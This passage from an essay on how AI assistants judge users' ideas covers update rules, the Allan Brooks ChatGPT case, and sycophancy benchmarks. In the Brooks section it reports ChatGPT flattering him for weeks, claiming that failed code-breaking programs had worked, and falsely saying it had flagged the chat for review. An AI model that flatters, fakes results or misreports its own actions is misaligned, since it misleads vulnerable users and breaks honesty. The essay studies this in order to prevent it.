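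Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how to decide whether to raise a problem before or after doing what the user asked. In one, a user wants type annotations, which label the kinds of data a program handles, added to code that probably contains a bug. The model adds the annotations and then points out the bug. In the other, a user who is quitting his job tomorrow wants a resignation letter, but he said earlier that saving for a home is a priority. The model raises the conflict before drafting anything.

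When the assistant raises a doubt should depend mainly on how easily the user can undo the mistake. A user can fix a bug next week but may not be able to get back a job they quit. The assistant should write the clinic user's web page, then suggest in one sentence that she ask for deposits. If she wants help cashing in her retirement savings to pay for development, it should raise its doubt before helping. In both cases it should state the concern briefly and, once she understands it, respect her decision, as OpenAI asks. Smaller criticisms, such as a dull product name, can wait until she asks for them.

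### The same idea at a later stage

The right advice can change even if the chance of success doesn't, because the user shouldn't count money she can no longer get back. In the table, her chance stays at 11% and the value of success stays at $200,000.

| Already spent | Still to spend | Chance needed to break even | Advice at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 | 20% | Don't build yet |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 10% | Too close to call, so ask for deposits first |
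| $35,000 | $5,000 | 2.5% | Finish it |

An assistant that knows only the idea can't choose between these rows, so it should ask how much she has already spent and whether her earlier cost estimates were right. A project that always needs "just another $5,000" passes this calculation every time and can still use up all her money.

The stage also affects which criticisms are useful. When she has only a sketch, the details will probably change, so the assistant should focus on whether anyone wants the product. A missing consent form matters more just before launch. If she were building the software for fun, it might not need any chance of profit, and the assistant could just tell her whether she can make it work.

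### What people do with advice

Even good advice may not help the person who receives it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke et al., 2024) tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half received a GPT-4-based AI mentor on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers then surveyed both groups about their revenue and profits four times over two months.

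On average, the mentor made no detectable difference (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But Otis and colleagues also split the owners, as planned, by how well their businesses had done before the trial. The weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while the stronger half did about 15% better. The stronger half's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

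The 2024 working paper concluded that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the owners' questions nor the advice they received seems to explain the gap, and attributes it to which advice they chose to implement.

This suggests that a list of five plausible suggestions can be risky, because the user has to pick the good ones, and those who most need help may pick badly. A reply that recommends one cheap test and says when to stop leaves less to the user's judgment. But the trial didn't compare these two formats, and it tested a 2023 model with existing businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops.

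There is better evidence that testing ideas helps. In a trial that Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues reported in 2020, 116 Italian startups took a course on getting market feedback. A randomly chosen group learned to predict how their idea would perform and to test those predictions rigorously, as scientists do, while the rest followed their intuition. The founders who learned to test performed better and switched to a different idea more often, but were no more likely to give up early on. In a larger set of trials with 759 firms, published in 2024, the training did make founders more likely to abandon their ideas. Trained founders also tended to make a few major changes of direction instead of none or many.

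The founders in Camuffo's trials learned the method from instructors over many sessions, so a single reply from an assistant will probably have a smaller effect. The trials still support the last two parts of the answer, because founders in both groups were already collecting feedback, and the training added a prediction that the feedback could contradict.

Telling people to stop often doesn't work. Thomas Åstebro and colleagues surveyed inventors whom the Canadian Innovation Centre had advised to give up, and found that about half kept working on their inventions. Some were right to continue, if their goal was to reach the market. Across both periods in the Canadian data, 41 of the 800 ideas rated D or E eventually went on sale. If about half of those 800 inventors carried on, roughly one in ten of those who did reached the market. But many inventors who got their product on sale still lost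 money, as the returns on D-rated ideas showed.

An assistant should expect that many users will ignore a "no", and write the answer so that it helps them too. If the clinic user has already decided to go ahead, she can still ask for the five deposits before she spends the $40,000.

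## Keeping or changing the assessment when the user objects

A user who objects to an assessment may be right, because the assistant could have missed a fact or made a mistake, so it should take each objection seriously. How far the assistant should change its estimate depends on whether the user offers new evidence, a better argument or mere insistence. New evidence is a fact about the idea that the assistant didn't have. A better argument shows that the assistant reasoned badly from facts it already had. Mere insistence repeats the claim, often with more feeling.

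### Three objections from the clinic user

The assistant has told the clinic user that she has an 11% chance of raising a Series A round and needs a 20% chance to break even. Here is how the estimate should change if she makes only one of these objections.

| Her objection | Kind | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Four of the five practices have paid the deposit." | New evidence | 33% |
| "Hardly any startup that fails has five pre-orders, so you've underrated mine." | Better argument | 16% |
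| "I've thought about this for months, and I know it will work." | Insistence | 11% |

The deposits are the result of the test the assistant proposed. It had said in advance that three or more would multiply her odds by four, so it should now raise its estimate to 33% and advise her to start building. It should keep the factor of four, because a factor chosen after good news is likely to be too high.

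But the assistant can't see her bank account. Suppose one in ten founders who fail such a test would still report passing it. Then 82% of founders who will succeed would report passing (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), as would 28% of those who will fail (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). That lowers the ratio to 2.9 and her chance to about 26%. She should still go ahead, but the assistant could ask to see the payments first.

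Her argument about pre-orders is partly right. The assistant reached 11% by assuming that 40% of future successes and 10% of future failures have five pre-orders at this stage, a ratio of four. She points out that startups that fail have often built their product before talking to a customer, so 5% is more realistic than 10%. That change alone would double the ratio to eight and raise her chance to about 20%. But some startups that succeed also build first, so the 40% is probably too high as well. If the assistant lowers it to 30%, the ratio is six and her chance is about 16%. Her chance rises because the share for failures fell by half and the share for successes by only a quarter. If both had fallen by half, it would have stayed at 11%.

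A user's insistence that an idea will work is weak evidence, since most founders believe in their ideas. If 90% of future successes and 85% of future failures would say they know it will work, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and an estimated 10.9% chance of success rises to 11.5%. An assistant that counted each repeat as fresh evidence would reach 18% after ten repeats and 68% after fifty, although the user had added no new information. The assistant should ask once what makes the user so sure, because the answer may contain a fact or an argument. If it doesn't, the assistant can briefly restate the estimate and what would change it.

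An assistant's downward revisions should also add up to about as much as its upward ones. Before the deposit test, there was a 27% chance that the estimate would rise to 33% and a 73% chance that it would fall to 3%. The average is 0.27 × 33% + 0.73 × 3%, or about 11%, which was the estimate before the test. If an assistant's estimates nearly always rise when users object, it is either giving in to them or failing to allow for the fact that people report good news more readily than bad. So if the clinic user returns after a week and doesn't mention the deposits, the assistant should ask about them.

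### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-documented failure of this kind, the assistant argued the user out of his own doubts. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* reproduces a New York Times investigation of the transcript, which is more than 3,000 pages long. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He said mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

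By midnight ChatGPT was calling Brooks's ideas revolutionary. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

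Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break codes with the theory, and when these made little progress, it pretended they had worked. It told him he had cracked the encryption that protects global payments and urged him to warn the authorities. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, barely ate, and watched for agents when he took his son to school. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT helped him explain that away too.

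Almost nobody he wrote to replied, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious. By then nothing could count against the theory, because either a reply or silence would have been taken as support. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the ideas for the Times, found that they mixed the precise technical meanings of words with their everyday ones.

Google's Gemini eventually ended Brooks's delusion, but not on his first try. According to Milton, Brooks had earlier described the theory to Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern Einstein if it were viable. On May 24 he opened a new chat and asked neutrally how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT said the work was fake. The Times credits the new chat,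 because Gemini received the whole scenario at once rather than piece by piece. The neutral question probably helped too, since the earlier, leading one had produced only flattery.

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use had contributed. The therapist he started seeing in July did not consider him psychotic.

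### Adler's analysis, OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcript and published *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces a long extract. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review and had submitted "multiple critical flags", but it had no way to do either. Adler told Nolan that even after four years working at OpenAI, he found these claims so convincing that he asked the company whether they were true (*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, 2025).

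Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the next gave general advice about checking the chatbot's answers. Eventually a support agent acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. This suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem automatically, though one conversation that ended badly can't show how common the problem is. Adler told Nolan that the company had such classifiers but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process.

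OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. Brooks was using GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. But OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so undoing that update didn't solve the problem.

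In November 2025 Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Besides damages, he wants warning labels, an independent monitor, and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses delusional beliefs or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called Brooks's experience heartbreaking. It had not filed a defense when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. Tech Justice Law, his lawyer's organization, filed three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026.

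Cases this extreme seem to be rare, but ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Santa Clara University cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of them, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate doesn't show how many had brought ChatGPT an idea.

### Why an assessment drifts

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After ChatGPT had called Brooks's theory revolutionary several times, more praise fitted the conversation better than a sudden rejection. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. She told the Times that advice to get some sleep would be a weak next line in a story about a world-changing discovery.

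Futurism reports that when Brooks accidentally changed the theory's name from "chronoarithmics" to "chromoarithmics" in his messages, ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment. The theory's supposed results could easily change in the same way.

The Times also tested other models. It gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asked them to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, at whatever point they took over. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Google's chatbot had rejected the theory in a new chat, so a Google model's acceptance of it partway through the old one is strong evidence that the earlier messages influenced the models' responses, although the two Google models may not have been the same version.

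Memory can carry the problem into new conversations. Toner pointed out that OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, so a new chat no longer started without that history. Reports of delusional chats and flattery from the model both seemed to increase at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing how much memory contributed.

Stanford HAI reports that, according to Jared Moore and his colleagues, spirals grow when a chatbot keeps affirming implausible ideas without the pushback a friend or therapist would give.

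The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with the clinic user. If the assistant politely writes that demand "seems strong", it may treat that remark as a fact thirty messages later and raise its estimate of her chance of success to 25%, although no practice has paid anything. It can prevent this by following four rules whenever she objects.

1. Keep a list of the facts and assumptions behind the estimate, and leave out the assistant's own opinions.
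2. Say which item the objection adds or corrects. If there isn't one, keep the estimate.
3. Recalculate from the base rate instead of adjusting the latest number.
4. Tell the user what changed and by how much.

The third rule matters most in a long conversation, where small concessions add up if the assistant starts each estimate from the previous one. Starting again from the base rate removes them.

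### Tests that last many turns

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, published in August 2025, tests for drift by simulating long conversations. One model plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns, and the model being tested isn't told that the user is simulated. Another model then checks for protective behavior, such as pushing back, and risky behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion. GPT-5 scored about 87 out of 100 and DeepSeek's R1 about 22, which suggests that a model's training has a big effect on how easily it drifts.

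In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (2025), Hong and colleagues put 17 models under sustained pressure and recorded how soon and how often they changed position. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted the pressure better. Having a model answer from a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates.

According to Milton, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts after releasing GPT-5 and says it reduced improper responses to users in distress by 65–80%. But a model could improve on this measure and still overrate the business plan of a founder who isn't in distress.

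Twenty turns is also short compared with Brooks's conversation, which had more than 5,000 exchanges. A model can also do well under pressure simply by being stubborn. If it refused to change its 11% estimate after four practices had paid deposits, it would fail the clinic user by ignoring new evidence.

### Getting a fresh judgment

After a long conversation, the user can describe the idea in a new session and ask for another assessment. For the clinic software, the description should include her skills and budget, the five unpaid pre-orders, and the definition of success, but leave out the earlier estimates, her hopes, and whose idea it is. If the new estimate is 10% and the old one was 30%, and no new evidence explains the difference, she should trust the new one more.

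This works only if she turns memory off and writes the description carefully. If the original assistant writes it, a phrase like "proven demand" could carry the old bias into the new session. The assistant can also make mistakes in the new session, so agreement between the two sessions doesn't prove that the idea is good.

A human expert can catch errors that every model shares. Joe Alary, another Canadian in Milton's article, believed that his chatbot was helping him discover a unified theory of physics. He spent more than $25,000 on equipment and hired programmers to build an interface for an AI companion. The programmers found that he had been saving over the same file every day and that it contained only meaningless pseudo-code. But experts cost money, and they rarely answer strangers who send them theories. Their silence is almost no evidence for or against a theory, because they would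 probably ignore most good ones too.

A test is harder to explain away if the passing result is fixed in advance, provided the test takes place outside the conversation. Brooks asked for tests, but ChatGPT ran them and reported that they succeeded, and he couldn't read the code well enough to check. The clinic user's deposits are a more reliable test because she can see whether the money arrives in her account. In mathematics, an independent proof checker can provide this kind of outside test.

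### A guide for people who think they have made a breakthrough

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide on the forum LessWrong, combines these checks for people in Brooks's position. Its warning signs include an AI confirming the breakthrough in a long chat or with memory on, a mixture of several fields, new terminology, words such as "quantum" and "recursive", and no previous publications in the area. It recommends three steps:

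1. Give a written account of the project to a leading model that hasn't seen it, ideally from a new account, and decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get.
2. State a specific hypothesis that an experiment could refute, publish the prediction and the planned analysis, and then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask other people for feedback.

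For the first step, the guide supplies a prompt for having a model judge whether the project is valid and new, whether the math is right, and whether the author may have been fooled. The prompt doesn't reveal who did the work, and it requires the model to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. The guide warns readers not to take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may talk them out of believing the criticism. It also warns that the new model could start misleading them once it sees what they want. Brooks did take Gemini's criticism back to ChatGPT, which defended the theory at first. He learned the truth only because he kept returning to Gemini.

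There is little evidence on how well the prompt works. One reader tried it on his essay about aging and cancer, which he described as crank-flavored. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay masterful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty. Eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because it still flattered people too readily. Both models are more than a year old.

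Even a good first check leaves plenty of doubt. Suppose that one in 1,000 claimed breakthroughs is real, and that a fresh session approves 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. Approval multiplies the odds that a claim is real by eight, but the chance is still only about 1 in 126. That may justify an inexpensive experiment, but it is far too low to justify warning governments.

Some readers objected that the guide could discourage genuine work. One argued that scientists can contribute without a hypothesis or an experiment, such as by building equipment or finding a simpler explanation of known results. The same reader added that strict requirements might make newcomers feel excluded. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but replied that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. Another reader recognized his own project in the warning signs and felt crushed. He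 kept working on it and later warned that people with sensible ideas could give up.

The guide says that an AI's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea, and eggsyntax told a skeptical commenter that real breakthroughs can't be ruled out in advance. That point is stronger now that Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in a proof certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Several of the warning signs, such as new terminology and AI-written code, could also describe a real discovery, so an assistant should treat them as reasons to check a claim, not to reject it.

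## Testing whether an advisor judges ideas well

A test of an advisor's judgment has to count separately how often it endorses bad ideas and how often it dismisses good ones, using ideas whose merits the testers can establish without asking the advisor. Standing firm under pressure doesn't show that an advisor judges ideas well.

### Two hundred ideas, 40 of them sound

Suppose testers collect 200 ideas, of which 40 are sound, meaning worth trying on the available evidence, and 160 are not. Three advisors judge every idea. The first endorses them all and the second rejects them all. The third is partly able to tell sound ideas from unsound ones, and endorses 30 of the 40 sound ideas and 40 of the 160 unsound ones.

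| Advisor | False endorsements | False dismissals | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises everything | 160 of 160 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 20% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 160 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 80% | 50% |
| Discriminates | 40 of 160 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The advisor that rejects everything has the highest accuracy, but only because most of the ideas are unsound. If 190 of the 200 were unsound, it would score 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound ideas endorsed and the share of unsound ideas rejected. Both thoughtless advisors score 50% on it.

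Which advisor is best for users also depends on how harmful each mistake is. Compared with rejecting everything, the discriminating advisor avoids 30 false dismissals and adds 40 false endorsements, so it is better if a false dismissal does more than about 1.33 times as much harm as a false endorsement. Compared with praising everything, it avoids 120 false endorsements and adds 10 false dismissals, so it is better unless a false dismissal does more than 12 times as much harm. The ratio can be that high if "yes" only means "run a $100 trial", in which case recommending the trial to everyone may be the best policy.

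In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 models. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, removed the results, and used the reviewers' ratings to label each proposal sound or unsound. With an ordinary prompt, the models on average endorsed 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When a strict prompt told the models to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they endorsed 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

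On the 200 ideas, these rates would raise accuracy from 39% to 71%, but balanced accuracy would fall slightly, from 58.9% to 58.2%. The strict prompt made the average model harsher but no better at telling the proposals apart. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.3%.

The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their ratings may reflect results that the models weren't given. To check this, machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still endorsed 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

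### The same idea from three people

In the first part of the test, the tester presents the same idea in separate conversations as the user's own, a stranger's and a rival's, and changes nothing else. *Syco-bench*, an older set of sycophancy tests, includes a simpler version that compares the user's idea with someone else's.

An advisor that goes by the facts gives the same verdict whether the idea is presented as the user's, a rival's, or a stranger's. A flattering advisor endorses an unsound idea when it is the user's and rejects a sound one when it is the rival's. Its verdict on the stranger's version shows how well it can judge when it has nobody to please.

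This works only if the user wants to hear that the rival is wrong. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) creates that motive by having the user bet a friend that Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest, and the model has to name the winner. In a test of ideas, the user could say she has bet a competitor $100 that his machine won't work.

The first-person and third-person versions of a test message should differ only in whose idea it is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that such messages often also differ in structure and in how certain the writer sounds. "I'm sure my machine will work" and "Someone has proposed a machine" would therefore make a poor comparison. The closing question should match too, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found more excessive praise when the user added "What do you think?"

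Testers should also record the advisor's verdict on feasibility separately from its general opinion, because an overall score could easily hide a shift in that verdict. In an experiment from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), AI judges scored research proposals labelled as their own or someone else's. Changing the label moved the feasibility scores one way and the scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality the other way.

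### Pairs that differ by one flaw

The second part uses pairs of ideas that are identical except that one has a fatal flaw. For example, one plan describes a countertop machine that plugs into the wall and draws half a liter of water from the air in an hour and a half. The other plan replaces the wall socket with a 10-watt solar panel. At 3 kilowatt-hours per liter, the panel would need 150 hours of full sun to produce that half liter.

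The advisor sees a sound version and a flawed version of an idea in separate conversations, and passes only if it endorses the sound one and rejects the flawed one. An advisor that praises everything or rejects everything never passes, and one that flips a coin each time passes a quarter of the time.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used published machine learning experiments to build 1,858 pairs of descriptions, one sound and one flawed. The typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed 2% of it. When models had to pick the sounder of two versions shown together, Claude Opus 5 was right 77.9% of the time, counting only pairs it got right whichever version came first. An advisor usually sees only one version, though. When models scored each version separately, on 1,000 of the pairs, Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score in 68.8% of cases,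 where guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse this way than when it could compare the two.

The flaws in the test proposals must be hard to spot. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and swapped their datasets and measurements for ones from a different field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But with the same ordinary prompt, the model had endorsed about 35% of the proposals that were weak to begin with. A test that used only blatant flaws would therefore greatly overstate how well the model judges proposals.

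Omissions seem to be harder to detect than inserted mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he began deleting important sentences as well as changing them. The best AI system he tested found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A similar test for an advisor would be a founder's plan that never mentions the cost of finding customers.

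Litvak's test doesn't include versions of the papers without the planted errors, so it can't measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 found 66 of the errors while making 704 comments, about 70 per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. An advisor that raised 70 objections to every plan would catch most planted flaws, but it would also discourage nearly everyone.

The grader should also check that the advisor rejected the flawed version for the right reason. Ebadian and colleagues did this for pairs that a model got right in only one of the two orders. In its correct answers to these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 76% of the time.

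The test question should be as open as a real user's. An advisor asked "Which of these two is flawed?" knows that there is a flaw, and this kind of hint improved the models' scores in Tampered ML. In *ProReviewer* (2026), seven AI systems wrote ordinary reviews of 115 papers, each with one planted error, and the best system mentioned the error in only 27% of its reviews. Those systems used fairly weak models, so the open question isn't the only reason for the low figure.

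### Strange ideas and recent results

An advisor could pass the first two parts by rejecting whatever seems odd, if all the sound ideas in them are conventional. The third part therefore uses ideas that are sound but strange. One example is training rats to find landmines, which seems absurd but has helped clear minefields in Mozambique and Cambodia.

Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind models' wrong choices and found that the models sometimes treated common practice as proof of quality. In one case, a model preferred a flawed experiment because it followed the usual practice in its field, and criticized the sound alternative as less standard. These examples show that models make this mistake, but not how often.

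Each strange idea in the test needs a flawed version that is just as strange. Otherwise an advisor that favors anything unusual would score well. For example, the idea of training rats to recognize a smell could be paired with a version in which the trainers reward the rats at random, so the rats never learn which smell matters.

Every current model's training data includes the landmine rats, so that example no longer tests judgment. The fourth part of the test avoids this outcome leakage by using ideas whose results appeared after the model's training ended. Ho and colleagues tried this with proposals from 2026 and models trained before then. The models endorsed 77.5% of the unsound proposals, compared with 73.9% across all years, so memorization of the papers doesn't seem to explain their verdicts.

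Such a collection goes out of date with each new model, and publishing it speeds this up. Litvak released his papers and errors anyway, because he thought the method was worth more than the examples and that finding ten new papers would be easy.

### Who can grade the answers

The answer key for a test with planted flaws can be wrong. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of their pairs are valid, based on a check of some of them by people with graduate training in machine learning. In many of the invalid pairs, the supposed flaw was a reasonable alternative. The reviewers also checked 79 pairs that three leading models had all failed, and confirmed the flaw in only 52. Testers should recheck any item that several good advisors fail.

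Experts are the obvious graders for ideas without a planted flaw, but they often disagree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) presents PBIG-DATA, a dataset of 3,109 expert scores on 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. All the experts had at least five years of experience in the relevant field. The score closest to feasibility is technical validity, which runs from 1 (the patented technology seems unsuitable) to 4 (it could support a finished product).

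The table shows agreement in two of the three fields (again, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| What experts scored | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Size of the market | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The experts agreed no better than chance on whether the technology would work. This result may overstate their disagreement, because they scored technical validity only for ideas that were clear enough to assess, and agreement scores tend to fall when the worst cases are left out. The chemistry figures also come from only four experts. Still, one expert's verdict on feasibility is a weak standard for testing an advisor on ideas like these.

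Hirota and colleagues found more agreement about which ideas belonged in the better half, and concluded that the experts have different but consistent standards. But the comparison exaggerates the improvement, because their measure for the better half divides the number of ideas both experts picked by the number either picked. Two people choosing halves at random would score about 0.33 instead of 0. The better evidence for consistent standards is that a model could learn them. Given an expert's own past scores, the model's top half for technical validity included 62% of that expert's top half, compared with 46%, no better than chance, when it was given other experts' scores.

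Testers can limit the test to ideas on which experts agree, as Ho and colleagues did when they dropped papers with middling or conflicting ratings. This gives a cleaner answer key but removes the hard cases, where users probably most need advice.

Experts may also be unfair to strange ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from researchers on hypotheses that AI had generated from the researchers' own papers. The researchers rated a hypothesis as more feasible the more it resembled their own. That may be fair, since they had chosen their own hypotheses carefully, but a panel that favors familiar ideas would mark an advisor down for endorsing a sound but unfamiliar one.

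AI judges are cheaper, but Bao and colleagues found that the ones they prompted agreed only weakly with the researchers, with no correlation above 0.35 on any quality, including feasibility. The researchers scored weak hypotheses harshly, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the AI judges to use extreme scores barely helped. If a test used scores from AI judges like these in place of expert scores, an advisor that praised nearly everything would seem to agree with the experts.

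### How writing style affects AI judges

AI judges also respond to how an idea is written. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 600 ideas from research papers and had a model rewrite each one in several styles, for example to make it longer, grander or more confident. Other versions changed the substance by adding a logical flaw or removing the support for the idea while keeping the persuasive language. Human checkers found that 93% of a sample of style rewrites kept the original content.

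Writing style affected feasibility scores more than any other scores except clarity. It also replaced about 16% of the top 30 ideas, so if the top 30 were funded, about five would be chosen because of how they were written.

The judges were poor at noticing substance. They scored the better of two versions higher only 50% of the time, which is a little better than guessing because Ji and colleagues counted ties as failures. When the strong version was written plainly and the weak one persuasively, the judges scored the strong one higher 55% of the time. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style made little difference overall. A separate model trained to detect style and warn the judges raised the first figure from 50% to 76% and the second from 55% to 90%.

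Style seemed to have almost no effect on one judge's scores in one setting, but only because the judge gave nearly every version the same score. Like the advisor that rejects everything, this judge looks good on one measure and is useless on the other.

All six judges were openly available models, some of them small, so the leading commercial models may do better. The safest approach is to write both versions of every pair in the same plain style. An AI that grades the advisor's replies may also reward a polished answer over a correct one, so it should compare each reply with the answer key instead of rating its quality.

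### Executed and untested ideas

A polished text can also make an untested idea look as good as one that someone has carried out. Li and Chen (2026) tested this with 26 early research ideas in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. For each idea, they took the next version that the original researchers had carried out, removed the results, and paired it with an untested version that an AI had written in one attempt. A newer AI judge chose the better text in each pair, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the texts was reversed.

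| Quality judged | Researchers' version preferred | Untested version preferred | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The judge preferred the untested version overall in ten pairs. On feasibility, it preferred the untested version 16 times and the version that researchers had carried out 8 times. With so few pairs, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The untested versions were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504.

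Li and Chen conclude that a judge reading only the text often can't tell an executed idea from an untested one, but the judge was asked which idea was better, not which had been tried. An untested idea can be the better one, and because nobody carried out the AI's versions, the ten verdicts could be right. The study does show that execution gave an idea no visible advantage on feasibility, although it is some of the best evidence that an idea is feasible.

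Letting the judge search the literature didn't solve the problem. On novelty, it preferred the researchers' version 19–3 without search but only 13–9 with it. The search found work related to the researchers' specific claims, but several of the AI's claims were too general to match anything, so they went unchallenged. Li and Chen recommend that a judge record such claims as unsupported. The judge's failure to challenge them is another reason to be wary of AI verdicts on novelty, which can also reverse when the prompt changes.

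### Why outcomes are an imperfect answer key

Using real outcomes may avoid all these disagreements, but only for ideas that someone tries. Suppose users follow the discriminating advisor's advice on the 200 ideas, trying the 70 it endorsed and dropping the other 130. Even if every trial revealed whether the idea was sound, the testers would discover the 40 false endorsements but none of the ten false dismissals.

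Some users will ignore a "no", as about half of the Canadian inventors did, but they are probably more confident or better informed than those who stop, so their results may not be representative. A fairer method is to pick rejected ideas at random and pay for a cheap trial of each. If the testers tried 26 of the 130 rejected ideas, they would expect to find two of the ten sound ones, with about a 10% chance of finding none. A precise estimate of false dismissals would need many more ideas. The Nigerian business plan competition, which awarded most of its grants by lottery, shows that funding plans at random is possible.

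Effort and luck also affect results. Li and Chen point out that citations and awards reflect an idea's execution, timing and authors as well as its quality. Suppose an advisor correctly judges all 200 ideas, of which 40 are sound and 160 are unsound. If 60% of the sound ideas succeed and 5% of the unsound ones succeed by luck, there will be 24 + 8 = 32 successes. If we grade the advisor by outcomes, it will seem to have wrongly dismissed eight of the 32 successes (25%) and wrongly endorsed the 16 sound ideas that failed.

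Assigning ideas to people at random helps because it stops the most capable people from choosing the best ideas. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* used random assignment for this reason, but each idea got only one attempt, so a good idea could still fail because of one researcher's mistake. Several independent attempts at each idea would help separate its quality from the researcher's skill, but would take several times the work. Grading the advisor's stated probabilities over many ideas takes less work, since a good forecast allows for bad luck.

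The hardest problem is that advice can change the outcome. Suppose two founders have equally good ideas, and an advisor gives one a 60% chance and the other 10%. The first borrows money and hires help, while the second gives up. If the first then succeeds, both forecasts will look accurate even though the ideas were equally good. Advice can also change the idea itself. If the clinic user learns from her advisor that small practices won't pay and sells to dentists instead, her success is weak evidence of whether the advisor judged her original plan correctly.

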